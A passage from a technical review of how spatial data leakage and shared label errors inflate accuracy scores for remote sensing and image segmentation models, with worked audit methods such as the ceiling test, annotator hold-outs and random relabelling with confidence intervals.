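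They object that a map's accuracy is its average accuracy over the whole mapped area, including places close to training data. A block split tests only places far from training data, which may be a small part of the map. Suppose, for example, that a model is right at 90% of places within a kilometre of a training plot and at 60% of places further away.

- If the plots are spread evenly and 95% of the region lies within a kilometre of one, the map is 88.5% accurate. A random split gives about 90%, which is nearly right, but a block split that tests only distant places gives 60%.
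- If the plots are bunched together and only 10% of the region lies within a kilometre of one, the map is 63% accurate. Now the block split is nearly right. The random split still gives 90%, because most test plots have a training plot close by.

In a biomass mapping experiment by Wadoux and colleagues, ordinary cross-validation had a smaller bias than spatial cross-validation. Both did poorly when the data were strongly clustered, but spatial cross-validation did worse. The researchers recommend avoiding both and checking the map at a probability sample of places, in which every place in the region has a known chance of selection. The average over such a sample is an unbiased estimate of the map's accuracy, even if neighbouring places resemble each other. They later worked on the clustered case in *Dealing with clustered samples for assessing map accuracy by cross-validation* (de Bruin,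 Brus and colleagues, 2022).

The usual reply is that the two sides measure different things. Kattenborn and colleagues accept that spatial autocorrelation doesn't bias the estimate of a map's accuracy if the test sample represents the mapped area. But they argue that most remote sensing researchers want to know how well a method will work on new images from new places. Kang makes the same point about farm vehicles, which have to drive in fields that were not in the training data. These vehicles will meet the conditions that Wadoux and colleagues consider too pessimistic for judging a map.

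The right split therefore depends on where people will use the model. A model that will fill the gaps between evenly spread survey plots should be tested at typical distances from those plots, and a block split may greatly understate its accuracy. If the model will map another forest or country, the test images should come from places absent from the training data. The Black Forest result is best read as showing that the random test overstated how well the model would perform at a new site. It does not show that a species map of the original sites would have been 28% worse than reported.

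Nowosad, Meyer and colleagues (2026) write that researchers agree on the value of an independent probability sample but disagree on what to do without one, which is the more common situation. In Ploton and colleagues' data, for example, the field plots formed dense clusters with large unsampled areas between them, so neither a random split nor a single block split could represent the whole map.

### Buffers, and reporting both scores

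A block split on its own leaves training and test items touching along every boundary. Evaluators can prevent this by adding a buffer, a strip between the two areas from which they use no data. For the Kathmandu blocks, the team dropped two scenes from the training side of each boundary.

The buffer width needed depends on the kind of leakage. Preventing shared pixels only requires 2r + 1 pixels between centres. Reducing spatial autocorrelation can require a much greater distance, which varies with the landscape and what is being mapped. In the Black Forest photographs, the similarity between tiles fell steeply over the first 20 metres. In central Africa, biomass was correlated over distances of up to about 120 kilometres.

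Separating training and test tiles by distance alone may not be enough either. Black Forest tiles from the same photograph were more alike than tiles from different ones, even beyond the distance over which similarity fell steeply. Tiles in one photograph share the same light, season and camera settings. Kattenborn and colleagues therefore recommend testing on whole photographs that were kept out of training and taken at different places and times.

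Ploton and colleagues also used buffers to measure how accuracy changes with distance. They picked a test square, removed all training squares within a certain radius, trained the model on the rest and predicted the biomass of the test square. They did this for 1,000 squares and radii of up to 150 kilometres. With no buffer, the model explained 50% of the variation in biomass. With a buffer of 50 kilometres it explained about 15%, and beyond 100 kilometres almost nothing. A curve of accuracy against distance is more useful than a single score, because readers can look up the accuracy at the distance that matches their intended use. But producing one takes a lot of computing, because the model has to be retrained for every test square and radius.

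Buffers also use up data, and on a small image they can make some models impossible to test. On Salinas, Faghih and colleagues excluded every pixel whose 5-pixel patch reached into the buffer or another set. This left 94% of the test pixels but only 68% of the training pixels. They couldn't test one large model, HyperSIGMA, because it needs patches 33 pixels wide and no training area had room for a patch wider than 25. They recommend that researchers report both the patch size and the distance between training and test data, because neither figure alone is enough to rule out overlap.

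When it is unclear how people will use a model, Parajuli and colleagues recommend reporting both a random and a block score and treating the two as bounds on the true performance. These bounds are a reasonable guide, but a model may do worse in a new region than on any held-out block if the region is less like the training data. Both scores can also be too high if the labels are wrong.

### Label errors on both sides of the split

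Even with a block split, the training and test labels can contain the same mistakes. For the Black Forest data, people outlined the trees at all 47 sites by looking at images, with help from ground observations. The block split would lower the score if the model had learned details of particular sites, but not if it had learned a labelling habit that was the same everywhere. A probability sample wouldn't help either if the same people labelled it in the same way. The central African study avoided this particular problem because its reference data came from trees measured in the field.

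A careful split can't show whether a label is wrong, even when the models' predictions differ from it. On Salinas, all ten models misclassified the same 1,156 pixels, judged by the labels, in each of five training runs. In the run that Faghih and colleagues examined most closely, 83% of the errors on pixels that every model misclassified assigned one particular class to pixels labeled as another. They conclude that the two classes have spectra too similar for any of the models to separate. They may be right, but the results could look the same if some of those pixels were mislabeled. Finding out would take a separate check of the labels, which a later section combines with tests of the split. Holding out more land or widening the buffer would not settle it, because the labels there come from the same source.

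## What happens when labels come from an existing map or an algorithm?

Drawing labels by hand is slow, so developers often take them from an existing map or generate them with an algorithm. If the test labels come from the same source as the training labels, their errors may raise or lower a model's score, depending largely on whether the errors can be predicted from the image.

### Which label errors does a model learn?

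A model learns which label usually goes with which appearance. Suppose a map covers 1,000 pixels of pasture and wrongly labels 200 of them as cropland. If the 200 errors are scattered at random, most pixels that look like pasture still have the right label, so the model would learn to label them all as pasture. Tested on labels with similar errors, it would score only 80% even though all its answers were right. If the 200 errors are instead exactly the wet pixels, which look darker, the model would learn to label dark pasture as cropland. It would then score 100% on labels with the same errors, although only 80% of its answers were right.

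A large network can also memorise individual wrong labels, but this doesn't raise its score on separate test data because the network can't predict random errors in images it has never seen.

*Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) explains the difference by how networks train. Each example adjusts the network's weights. Random errors shift the weights in many directions and largely cancel out, while systematic errors all shift them the same way. In the paper's tests on small photographs, accuracy held up when few labels were systematically wrong but collapsed when many were.

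Vorontsov and Kadoury (2021), in *Label noise in segmentation networks*, tested random and consistent errors in outlines of brain tumours. When they distorted the training outlines at random, the overlap between the models' outlines and the correct ones fell by at most 4% to 6%, even with unrealistically large distortions. Shifting every outline by the same 5 pixels lowered the overlap by about 10%. However, they drew a new random distortion each time an image was used in training, so the model could average over many versions of one outline, whereas the errors in real labels stay the same throughout training.

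Random errors can still do harm. When Vorontsov and Kadoury permanently swapped outlines between some of the images, the models did far worse than if those images had been left out. *Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training* (2026) found the same contrast in heart ultrasound, where a standard network performed fairly well when the errors in its training outlines were random and less well when they were systematic.

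Labels made by an algorithm are likely to contain systematic errors, because the algorithm applies the same rules to every image. These errors are often more harmful than random ones, but not always. *From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026) compared training on labels from BiomedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and text, with training on labels that were wrong equally often but at random. It measured the results by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). On the PCAM benchmark, where 27.2% of the labels in each set were wrong, BiomedCLIP's labels gave an AUC 0.09 to 0.11 lower than the randomly wrong labels did. On chest X-rays with 15 classes, BiomedCLIP's labels gave slightly better results.

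### Can a model be more accurate than its labels?

If most label errors are random, a model can be more accurate than the labels it learned from. *From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps* reports a probable case in Maine. The labels came from the Cropland Data Layer, a map that the US Department of Agriculture makes each year with a classifier trained on farmers' reports and satellite images. The team reduced the map's classes to cultivated and non-cultivated land, then trained a random forest on data from AlphaEarth, a model that summarises a year of satellite observations as 64 numbers for each 10-metre pixel.

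Two people labelled 385 randomly chosen points in an area set aside from training. The model agreed with their final labels at 95.3% of the points and the Cropland Data Layer at 91.7%. Treating the human labels as correct, the points divide as follows:

| | Layer right | Layer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 345 | 22 |
| Model wrong | 8 | 10 |

With only two classes, the model and the layer agree wherever both are right or both are wrong, which is at 355 points (92.2%). Using the layer as the reference would therefore have understated the model's accuracy by about 3 percentage points.

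The model was much more likely to be wrong where the layer was wrong (31% of those points) than elsewhere (2%). Its accuracy measured against the layer is still lower than its true accuracy, because it repeated fewer than half of the layer's errors.

Testing against the layer would also have hidden most of the difference between two models. The team had also fine-tuned a neural network called TerraMind for the same task. It was correct at 360 points, compared with 367 for the random forest. Against the layer, the two would have scored 354 and 355. Even the seven-point difference could be due to chance.

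The team suggests that the random forest smoothed out isolated errors in the layer. Some of these errors probably come from the layer's 30-metre cells. Where a cell straddles the edge of a field, all nine 10-metre pixels inside it get the same label, even though some cover a different type of land. But the random forest would have learned any mistake that the layer makes consistently for one type of land. The team accepts that it can't tell from its data how many of the remaining errors are of that kind.

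The human check was only partly independent, because the interpreters, two of the paper's authors, also worked from images. They initially disagreed at 34 points, more than twice the 14 points that separate the model from the layer. They settled 28 of these by taking the more confident answer and the other six by re-examining them together. Many of the disputed points showed pasture, fallow fields or recently disturbed ground.

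At such places the layer may sometimes be right and the interpreters wrong, because the farmers' reports include information that can't be seen from above. For example, hay counts as cultivated and pasture does not, but the two can look alike. If the model and the interpreters made the same mistake, the model's 95.3% is too high. On the other hand, 27 of the layer's 32 apparent errors were at points where both interpreters independently chose the other class. Visiting the 40 points where the model, the layer and the interpreters did not all agree would settle most of the question.

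An earlier study of trees in New York produced a larger improvement. Albrecht, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Urban Forests from Auto-Generated Segmentation Maps*, labelled trees automatically from airborne lidar. Their rules picked out places where laser pulses bounced back from several heights, as they do from branches and leaves. Building edges produce a similar pattern, so the rules marked many of them as trees. The team then trained a U-Net, a network that labels every pixel, to find trees in aerial photographs.

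| | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based labels | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| U-Net trained on the rule-based labels | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| U-Net trained on the city's land-cover map | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.71 |

The U-Net avoided most of the false trees, perhaps because the edge of a roof doesn't look much like a tree in a photograph. But its recall was no better than the labels' recall. Training on the city's map raised recall to 0.81, which means that many of the missed trees were visible in the photographs. The model trained on the rule-based labels had probably learned to leave out the same kinds of trees as the rules. A test against those labels would have counted the false trees it rejected as errors and the real trees it left out with the rules as correct.

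The city's map was also the reference for all these scores, and its makers had used the same lidar survey, along with building outlines and photographs. Any trees that the survey recorded poorly could therefore be missing from both the rule-based labels and the reference. The second U-Net also had an advantage because it was trained on the map it was tested against.

### Labels from volunteers

Volunteers can make systematic errors too. Hockerts, Stewart and colleagues (2026), in *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty*, trained models to recognise animals in photographs from automatic cameras in Kenya. At least 12 online volunteers labelled each training image, and an expert labelled the test images. Copying the volunteers' mistakes therefore could not raise a model's score unless the expert had made the same mistakes.

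The team trained models on images where all the volunteers agreed, at least 90% agreed, or at least 66% agreed. The 66% set contained more doubtful labels but also more difficult photographs. Models trained on it did best overall, especially on images that volunteers found hard. For some species, models pretrained on a large collection of general photographs were at least as accurate as the volunteers. In this case, the benefit of harder examples outweighed the harm from extra label errors.

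The models' mistakes depended on how many images of each species they were trained on. With 700 training images per species, they mistook plains zebras for the rarer Grévy's zebras about as often as the reverse. When the team used all the available images, the models tended to mistake the rarer zebra for the common one, as the volunteers did. The same happened with two kinds of guineafowl.

Wrong labels may not have caused this bias. A model trained on far more images of plains zebras than of the rarer species will tend to predict plains zebra in doubtful cases, even if every label is correct. People who expect the common species may do the same.

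Hockerts and colleagues don't report how much the volunteers' labels would have inflated measured accuracy. Volunteers also classified the expert's test images, so the inflation could be calculated by scoring each model twice on those images, once against the expert's labels and once against the volunteers' majority answer. The expert also worked from photographs, so a second expert's labels would be a useful check on the most difficult images.

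### How much do faulty training labels cost?

In *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models under Calibrated Label Errors*, Saif, Rahman and colleagues (2026) compared errors that are common in maps while keeping label quality equal. They did about 10,000 training runs on ten remote sensing data sets, using nine encoders. An encoder is the part of a model that turns an image into numerical features. Eight of the encoders had already been trained on large image collections, and one had not.

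The team added four types of error to the training labels:

- *Shift*: the labels of each tile move by some distance in a random direction, as when a map doesn't line up with an image.
- *Coarse*: each block of pixels gets the block's most common label, as in a map with large pixels.
- *Boundary*: the outlines are loosely drawn.
- *Omission*: some objects are missing.

They adjusted the amount of each type of error until every set of faulty labels had the same mean IoU with the correct labels, usually 0.70. They then scored every model against the correct test labels. The harm from an error type is how many points of mean IoU (out of 100) a model loses by training on the faulty labels instead of the correct ones.

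At this level, the average drop in score ranged from 2.3 points on a land-cover data set to 15.4 on one of burned areas. Shifts caused the smallest drop on all nine data sets that had all four types of error. Coarse labels caused the largest drop on four of these data sets, omissions on three and loose boundaries on two. On the burned areas, the drop from loose boundaries was 1.7 points larger than that from shifts, and the drop from omissions was 4.8 points larger than that from loose boundaries. Coarse labels caused about the same drop as omissions.

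Random errors averaging out may partly explain why shifts did little harm, since each tile moved in its own direction. But shifts were still the least harmful type when the team used one-sided versions of the shift and boundary errors, so randomness can't be the whole explanation. The result may also depend on the target, because a small shift leaves most pixels correctly labeled in a large burned area but not in a narrow road.

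Six of the data sets also had two sets of real labels for the same pixels, one from a map or algorithm and a better one used as the reference. The mean IoU between the two sets ranged from 0.331 to 0.893, with a median of 0.623, so real labels were often worse than the simulated ones.

| Data set | Source of the weaker labels | Mean IoU with the reference | Pixels that differ | Cost in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
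| CloudSEN12 (clouds) | Cloud-detection algorithm | 0.331 | 26.5% | 32.4 |
| EnviroAtlas (land cover) | National map with 30-metre pixels | 0.483 | 42.2% | 24.6 |
| Chesapeake (land cover) | National map with 30-metre pixels | 0.571 | 21.2% | 21.4 |
| DFC2020 (land cover) | Global map with 500-metre pixels | 0.675 | 12.5% | 4.8 |
| Sen1Floods11 (water) | Brightness threshold in radar images | 0.691 | 7.9% | 10.6 |
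| Kuro Siwo (floods) | Maps made for emergency services | 0.893 | 1.1% | 0.8 |

For five of the six pairs, the team compared the real labels with simulated coarse labels, and the real ones reduced performance more in four. The comparison was uneven, because the simulated labels had a mean IoU of 0.70 or 0.85, whichever was closer, and three of those four sets of real labels were well below 0.70. The result therefore doesn't establish that real errors are more harmful than simulated ones. On the Chesapeake data, the real labels reduced performance by 21.4 points and the simulated ones by 12.1. When the team made the simulated labels as poor as the real ones, the difference shrank to 0.2 points. Most of the extra drop on that dataset therefore came from the number of errors in the real labels, and the type of error made little difference.

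Cleaning part of the data was sometimes worthwhile. On the burned areas, models trained with correct labels for a quarter of the tiles scored 14.4 points higher than models trained with coarse labels for all of them. On FLAIR-2, a data set of aerial photographs of France, there was no clear difference between models trained on a correctly labelled quarter of the data and models trained on the full set with objects missing from the labels.

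### Harm from training is different from inflation

Saif and colleagues tested every model against the better labels, so they measured real losses of accuracy rather than inflation. On the Chesapeake data, models trained on the better labels had an average mean IoU of 81.6, and those trained on the national map scored about 60 because of the map's errors.

To measure inflation, the team would need to rescore the second group of models on the same test tiles against the national map. If the models scored 75, for example, the inflation would be about 15 points. They could also score lower against the national map than against the better labels, as the cropland model did against the layer it had learned from.

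Saif and colleagues measured how often the models repeated wrong labels, but only on training images. With coarse labels on the burned areas, the five main models repeated 73% to 81% of the wrong labels. When objects were missing from the FLAIR-2 labels, they repeated 19% to 43%. The team treats these rates as upper limits because a model can also match a wrong label by chance.

The models repeated more than half of the wrong burned-area labels. The labels have only two classes, so repeating errors at that rate on test images would inflate overall accuracy. This seems possible, because the models had apparently learned to mark too little land as burned, and they would probably do the same in new images. Most of the wrong labels marked burned land as unburned, and the models repeated 79% to 88% of those, but only 15% to 22% of the labels that wrongly marked land as burned. Saif and colleagues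 advise against judging a map's accuracy by the labels used to train it, or by others from the same source.

### A map may answer a different question

A reference map can also raise scores because it shows something other than what the model is meant to find. Pant (2026), in *Auditing GeoFM Evaluation for Field-Extent Segmentation*, studied models that classify pixels as inside or outside a farm field. Detailed field outlines are scarce, so researchers sometimes substitute the cropland class of WorldCover, a global land-cover map from the European Space Agency. Pant compared the two kinds of label on the same satellite images from six countries.

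A random forest that classified each pixel separately had an AUC between 0.55 and 0.82 when the labels were field outlines, and between 0.79 and 0.96 when they came from WorldCover. In Cambodia, its AUC rose from 0.55, little better than guessing, to 0.90.

This increase doesn't measure label error, because the task also changed from finding fields to identifying cropland. Cropland has a recognisable colour, whereas telling whether a pixel is inside a particular field often requires looking at the pixels around it. In the five countries where Pant could compare them, WorldCover marked 22% to 70% of the pixels as cropland, but field outlines covered only 0.1% to 18%. A model could identify cropland perfectly and still be poor at finding fields. Some shared errors are likely because WorldCover is made from images taken by the same satellites, but the comparison can't separate their effect from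 that of the change of task.

The easier task also made the random forest look better than it was. On the field outlines, a U-Net had an AUC of 0.89 to 0.98, well above the random forest's in every country. An evaluator who relied on WorldCover might have concluded that the random forest was good enough.

The field outlines have problems too. In Kenya they cover only about 0.1% of the pixels, so many real fields may have no outline. If a model found those fields, the evaluation would count them as errors.

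### Canopy height maps and airborne lidar

A better reference can be hard to find for global maps, such as those of forest height. Many of these maps come from models trained on data from GEDI, a laser instrument on the International Space Station that measures forest height at scattered spots. Developers often test the maps on GEDI measurements held out from training. Some of GEDI's errors depend on the terrain and the forest, such as those on steep slopes and under dense canopy, and a model could learn these. GEDI also records the position of each spot with an average error of about 10 metres, but these errors are closer to random and should mostly make a map look worse than it is.

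Airborne lidar is more accurate than GEDI but covers only some regions, and few of them repeatedly. *ECHOSAT* (2026), which maps tree height over several years, cites this limited coverage as the reason for still testing a global map mainly against GEDI.

*CHMv2* (Brandt, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compared three earlier global maps with airborne lidar and found average errors of 4.9, 7.5 and 8.4 metres. It doesn't list the errors that the maps' developers reported against GEDI, so the comparison doesn't show how much the measured errors changed. Part of the error comes from the earlier maps' pixels, which are 10 or 30 metres wide and can't reproduce the gaps and single crowns in the much more detailed lidar reference.

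The model behind the new map, CHMv2, was trained on airborne lidar. Its average error was 3.0 metres against held-out airborne data and 3.1 metres against GEDI, a second instrument. Before the GEDI comparison, the team removed 66% of the GEDI measurements, many because of clouds or poor image quality and others because they conflicted with existing maps of tree height and land cover. Checking against existing maps removes faulty measurements, but it can also remove correct ones where those maps are wrong. If CHMv2 makes mistakes in the same places, its measured error against GEDI is too low.

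*Wall-to-wall maps of canopy height and aboveground carbon across the Atlantic Forest* (2026) presents a new map trained on airborne lidar from São Paulo state and compares both this map and the global map with lidar at several places in Brazil.

| Where the maps were tested | Average error of the regional map | Average error of the global map |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out patches in São Paulo state | 2.26 m | 4.14 m |
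| Southern Bahia | 2.82 m | 3.92 m |
| Santa Catarina | 3.48 m | 4.47 m |
| Rio Claro, São Paulo state | 5.47 m | 13.23 m |

The regional map was less accurate at all three independent sites than on the held-out patches. Label error is an unlikely explanation because the reference was airborne lidar in every case. The held-out patches probably resembled the training data more closely than the independent sites did, because they came from the same survey. In southern Bahia, the global map was slightly more accurate than on the patches, which suggests that the site was not simply harder to map.

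Rio Claro was difficult for both maps. It has old eucalyptus stands and native vegetation, with an average height of 28 metres, which the global map underestimated by 42%. The global map's average error of 3 metres came from airborne measurements, but it would have been of little use to a forest manager there.

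## How can an evaluator tell whether a score is inflated?

When a model repeats an error in the labels, the error is scored as a correct answer. Detecting these shared errors therefore takes extra information, which can range from an estimate of how often the labels are wrong to months of fieldwork. The easier tests can reveal shared errors or show that a model has learned the habits of particular annotators, but measuring how much the score is inflated requires an independent reference.

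### The ceiling test

If a share e of the labels is wrong, a model can agree with correct labels on at most 1 − e of the items. If it scores higher than that, it must be repeating wrong labels:

apparent accuracy = P(model agrees with a correct label) + P(model repeats a wrong label) ≤ (1 − e) + P(model repeats a wrong label)

so P(model repeats a wrong label) ≥ apparent accuracy − (1 − e)

For example, if 90% of the labels are correct and a model scores 96% against them, it repeats the wrong label on at least 6% of the items. Its true accuracy is therefore at most 94%, so its score is at least 2 points too high.

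A score above the ceiling isn't always inflated. If the same model scored 92%, it might repeat the label errors on 2% of the samples and correctly classify the other 8% that are mislabeled. Its score would then be 6 points below its true accuracy. The test proves inflation only when apparent accuracy exceeds 1 − e/2, which is 95% in this example.

In *From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps*, a study of cropland in Maine, the model's score was above the ceiling but still lower than its true accuracy. The model agreed with the official map at two more points than the map got right, but it avoided more of the map's errors than it repeated.

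A score can be inflated even if it is lower than the accuracy of the labels. If the labels are 90% accurate, a model that scores 85% could be repeating every wrong label, and its true accuracy would be 75%.

The label error rate, e, is hard to estimate. Radoux and colleagues write that photo interpretation is typically about 80% accurate, but they also cite a study in which individual operators ranged from 11% to 100%. A typical figure is therefore a poor substitute for an estimate from the labels in question. For a model that scores 93%, the test shows that the score is at least 6 points too high if the labels are 80% accurate, but it detects no inflation if they are 95% accurate.

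An evaluator can find a minimum value for e by having a second interpreter label the same items. Two interpreters' average error rate is at least half the rate at which they disagree. If they disagree on 20% of the items, and the test labels come equally from both, e is at least 10% and the ceiling is at most 90%. This minimum doesn't apply to labels that the two have discussed and corrected, which may be more accurate than either interpreter's own.

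### Stricter thresholds and harder cases

For outlined objects, an evaluator can recalculate the score at several matching thresholds without collecting new labels, so that the conclusion doesn't depend on a single threshold. Weinstein, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *A benchmark dataset for canopy crown detection and delineation*, tried intersection-over-union (IoU) thresholds from 0.3 to 0.6 for tree crowns and settled on 0.4, noting that the usual 0.5 is arbitrary.

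A good score at a strict threshold shows only that the model's boundaries are close to the annotator's. If the annotator drew neighbouring tree crowns as one, a model that copies the mistake exactly will pass at any threshold. Strict thresholds are more useful when the evaluator can compare scores on two sets of labels. In the study by Allen and colleagues, Detectree2's score fell more steeply between AP50 and AP75 on laser-derived labels than on hand-drawn ones, which could reflect either copied boundaries or poor alignment.

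An evaluator can check the alignment by moving the whole reference a short distance in each direction and recalculating the score. If the score is highest with the reference moved 40 centimetres east, the reference was probably misplaced. This check won't detect distortions that differ from one crown to the next.

Scoring easy and hard cases separately can show where to look for shared errors. An evaluator might group trees by height, or points by the interpreter's confidence. Stehman and Foody describe studies in which interpreters rate their confidence in each label and researchers calculate accuracy at each level. They expect accuracy to fall as confidence falls. If a model scores almost as well on the doubtful labels as on the certain ones, it may have learned how the interpreters guess. But the interpreters may also have been more accurate than they thought.

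The ceiling test also works within groups. Experts labelling points in the Amazon agreed only 48.8% of the time on second-growth forest. If that is the share of points on which two experts gave the same label, at least one of them was wrong on the other 51.2%, so their average error rate was at least 25.6%. A model that matched 85% of such labels would have to repeat the wrong label on more than 10% of the points, even if its overall score looked unremarkable.

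Breaking down a score against hand-drawn labels won't reveal trees that annotators never drew, because those trees aren't in any of the groups. To score hidden trees separately, the evaluator needs a reference that includes them.

### Holding out annotators

A block split tests whether a model works in areas it hasn't seen. An evaluator can also hold out annotators by training on some people's labels and testing on other people's.

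Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, tried this with three language data sets written by crowd workers, a few of whom had produced most of the examples. They trained the language model BERT on examples from most of the workers, tested it on examples from five others, and compared the result with that from a random split of the same size. They did this for five different groups of workers in each data set.

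On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower for all five groups. On CommonsenseQA, by contrast, the change ranged from a 9.5-point drop to a 6.5-point gain, but repeated runs varied by about as much. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the change ranged from a 4.6-point drop to a 2.5-point gain.

A drop in accuracy could just mean that the held-out workers wrote harder questions. To check this, the team held out one productive worker at a time, then moved 10% to 30% of that worker's examples into the training set and removed the same number of other examples. If the questions were just hard, a few examples shouldn't help much. Accuracy rose quickly by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA but hardly changed on MNLI, so on the first two datasets the model had been missing something specific to each worker.

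*What Gives the Answer Away?* (2020) reports a similar pattern for questions about television clips. The researchers left out each of ten annotators in turn, and in nine of the ten cases the model scored lower than when the same annotators had contributed to both the training and test data.

These results may not carry over directly to tree outlines. Workers who write questions leave a personal style in the text, and Geva and colleagues showed that BERT could often use it to identify the most productive workers. A drone photograph contains no trace of the person who will label it. A model trained on photographs can learn its annotators' habits, but it can't match a test image to one annotator's habits unless each person labelled a different kind of place.

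If each annotator labeled a different place, holding out an annotator also holds out a place. For images, it is better to have two people label the same tiles. The evaluator trains one model on each person's labels, then scores both models against both sets of labels on the same test tiles.

| | Scored against annotator A | Scored against annotator B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on A's labels | 0.75 | 0.65 |
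| Trained on B's labels | 0.66 | 0.74 |

In this invented example, each model scores higher against labels from the annotator who labeled its training data, so each has learned some of that annotator's habits. If both models had scored higher against annotator A's labels, that might only mean A labeled more consistently.

This test can't detect mistakes that both people make. The three annotators at the Frankfurt cemetery each drew about 300 too few outlines, so a model trained on one annotator's outlines could score well against the others' and still miss or merge many trees.

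### Relabelling a random sample

The most informative test is to relabel a random sample of test items using an independent reference, then compare the model's answer, the original label and the reference for each item. The people collecting the reference shouldn't know the model's answer or the original label.

Suppose an evaluator checks 400 items in two classes this way:

| | Label right | Label wrong |
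|---|---|---|
| Model right | 320 | 12 |
| Model wrong | 20 | 48 |

The model agrees with the label on 320 + 48 = 368 of the 400 items, so its apparent accuracy is 92%. It is right on 320 + 12 = 332, so its true accuracy is 83%. The inflation is 9 percentage points, which the evaluator can also calculate from the two cells where the label is wrong, as (48 − 12)/400.

To find the margin of error, count each shared error as +1, each item where only the label is wrong as −1, and everything else as 0. The inflation is the average of these values. If there are b shared errors and c items where only the label is wrong, out of n items in all, the 95% interval is:

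(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Here the square root is √(60 − 3.24) = 7.53, which gives a margin of 1.96 × 7.53/400, or 3.7 points. The estimated inflation is 9 points, with an interval from about 5.3 to 12.7. *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Erdoğan and Orekıcı Temel, 2016) gives this formula for comparing two medical tests on the same patients.

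The formula is less reliable for small samples. Erdoğan and Orekıcı Temel cite simulations in which it performed very poorly with 15 patients and only slightly better with 40. One remedy they describe is to add 1 to both b and c and 2 to n before calculating. This barely changes the result for the 400 items, but it changes the result more in a small pilot study. If a pilot of 40 items has 5 shared errors and 1 item where only the label is wrong, the original formula gives an interval from −1.6 to 21.6 points, and the adjusted one gives −3.4 to 22.4. Both intervals include zero, so neither is enough to determine whether the score is inflated.

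The labels in the main example are 85% accurate, so the ceiling test would have shown that the model repeats at least 28 wrong labels. It wouldn't have proved inflation, though, because the model's score of 92% is just below the 92.5% required.

The same calculation can show that a score is too low. For the Maine cropland map, b is 10 and c is 22, so the estimate is −3.1 points, with an interval from −6.0 to −0.3. In their own significance test, the researchers instead tested whether the model was more accurate than the official map, by comparing the 22 points where only the model was right with the 8 where only the map was right.

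Checking only the items where the model and the label disagree saves money, but it misses every shared error. In the example, the evaluator would check 32 items and find 12 wrong labels. Correcting them would raise the model's score from 92% to 95%, even though its true accuracy is 83%.

Visiting only the places where two interpreters disagree has a similar weakness. Radoux and colleagues' detailed map of Wallonia, which they used as the truth in their simulations, had been checked at 1,000 points. Two operators interpreted sharp aerial photographs, and someone visited the points where they disagreed or were unsure. Nobody would have visited a point where both operators confidently made the same mistake.

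An evaluator can still sample some kinds of item more heavily than others. Stehman and Foody explain that the estimates remain unbiased if the evaluator weights each item by the inverse of its chance of selection. Heavier sampling is important for rare classes. If forest loss covers 1% of a region, 400 random points will include only about four examples of it, so Stehman and Foody recommend sampling separately within each class on the map.

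Tree detection has no fixed list of items, so the evaluator has to sample plots instead. In each plot, the evaluator matches the model's predictions with the original outlines and with the independent ones, then compares precision and recall between the two sets. The margin of error should depend on how much the results vary between plots. Trees in the same plot tend to resemble each other, so treating 1,000 trees in 20 plots as 1,000 separate observations would make the result look more certain than it is.

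### Telling leakage and label error apart

Relabelling reveals wrong labels but not leakage. A model trained on neighbouring tiles may classify the test tiles correctly, so its predictions will match an independent reference even though it would do worse in a new area.

To separate the two problems, an evaluator can train the same kind of model under a random split and a block split, then score each version against both visual and independent labels. The training labels are the visual ones in every case. The results might look like this:

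| | Visual labels | Independent labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 94% | 82% | 12 points |
| Block split | 84% | 78% | 6 points |
| Difference | 10 points | 4 points | |

Label error causes the differences across the rows, and the split causes those down the columns. The model that appeared to be 94% accurate is right 78% of the time in new areas. The better estimate for places close to the training data is 82%.

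Label error adds 12 points under the random split but only 6 under the block split. This can happen because leakage lets a model repeat mistakes it couldn't otherwise predict. Suppose an annotator carelessly labels a beech as an oak, and the tree's crown spans a training tile and a test tile. A model that memorises the mistake in the first tile can repeat it in the second. Under a block split, the model can repeat only mistakes it can predict from how other trees look.

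Other patterns have different explanations:

- If scores fall down both columns but barely change across the rows, the problem is leakage and the labels are probably good.
- If they fall across both rows but not down the columns, the model has learned the labellers' systematic errors and there is little sign of leakage.
- If only the visual score falls under the block split, the random split was mainly helping the model to repeat wrong labels.
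- If scores are higher against the independent labels, the label errors are making the model look worse than it is.

The comparison works best if all four scores come from the same test items. The evaluator can choose these items first, then train two models on equally large training sets, one that includes the items' neighbours and one that excludes them. Otherwise, the evaluator could mistake an unusually difficult block or a shortage of training data for leakage.

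Parajuli and colleagues' Kathmandu study used only visual labels. The choice of split changed the scores more than the choice of model did. But nobody reviewed the hand-drawn labels a second time, and the team didn't measure agreement between annotators, so the effect of label error is unknown. Ploton and colleagues' study of African forests used field measurements under both splits, so it has no results for visual labels.

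### What makes a reference independent?

A useful reference has to rely on different evidence from the original labels. Stehman and Foody are less strict. They accept a reference made from the same images as the map if people produce it by a different method and with more care, and they allow the map's makers to interpret the images. This may be the only option for past land cover changes, where no better image exists. Such a reference can reveal careless mistakes but can't reliably reveal errors caused by the image itself, because the new interpreter may misread a shadow in the same way as the first.

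Some field data also depend on images. For the benchmark by Weinstein and colleagues, researchers stood beside trees with a tablet and drew each crown on an aerial image. They could see which trunk the branches belonged to, which is an advantage over working at a desk. But the team later removed crowns that were no longer visible in newer images, so these outlines can't be used to measure how many trees are missing from the images.

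The error rate of the reference also has to be known, at least roughly, because its mistakes can make inflation look larger than it is, as an earlier example showed. In an audit, the evaluator counts a shared error that doesn't exist whenever the model and the label are both right and the reference is wrong. (The next section deals with corrections for this.)

Rechecking only the apparent shared errors would remove some of these mistakes but bias the estimate downwards. It is better to recheck a random sample of all the items, without telling the checkers which ones count as errors.

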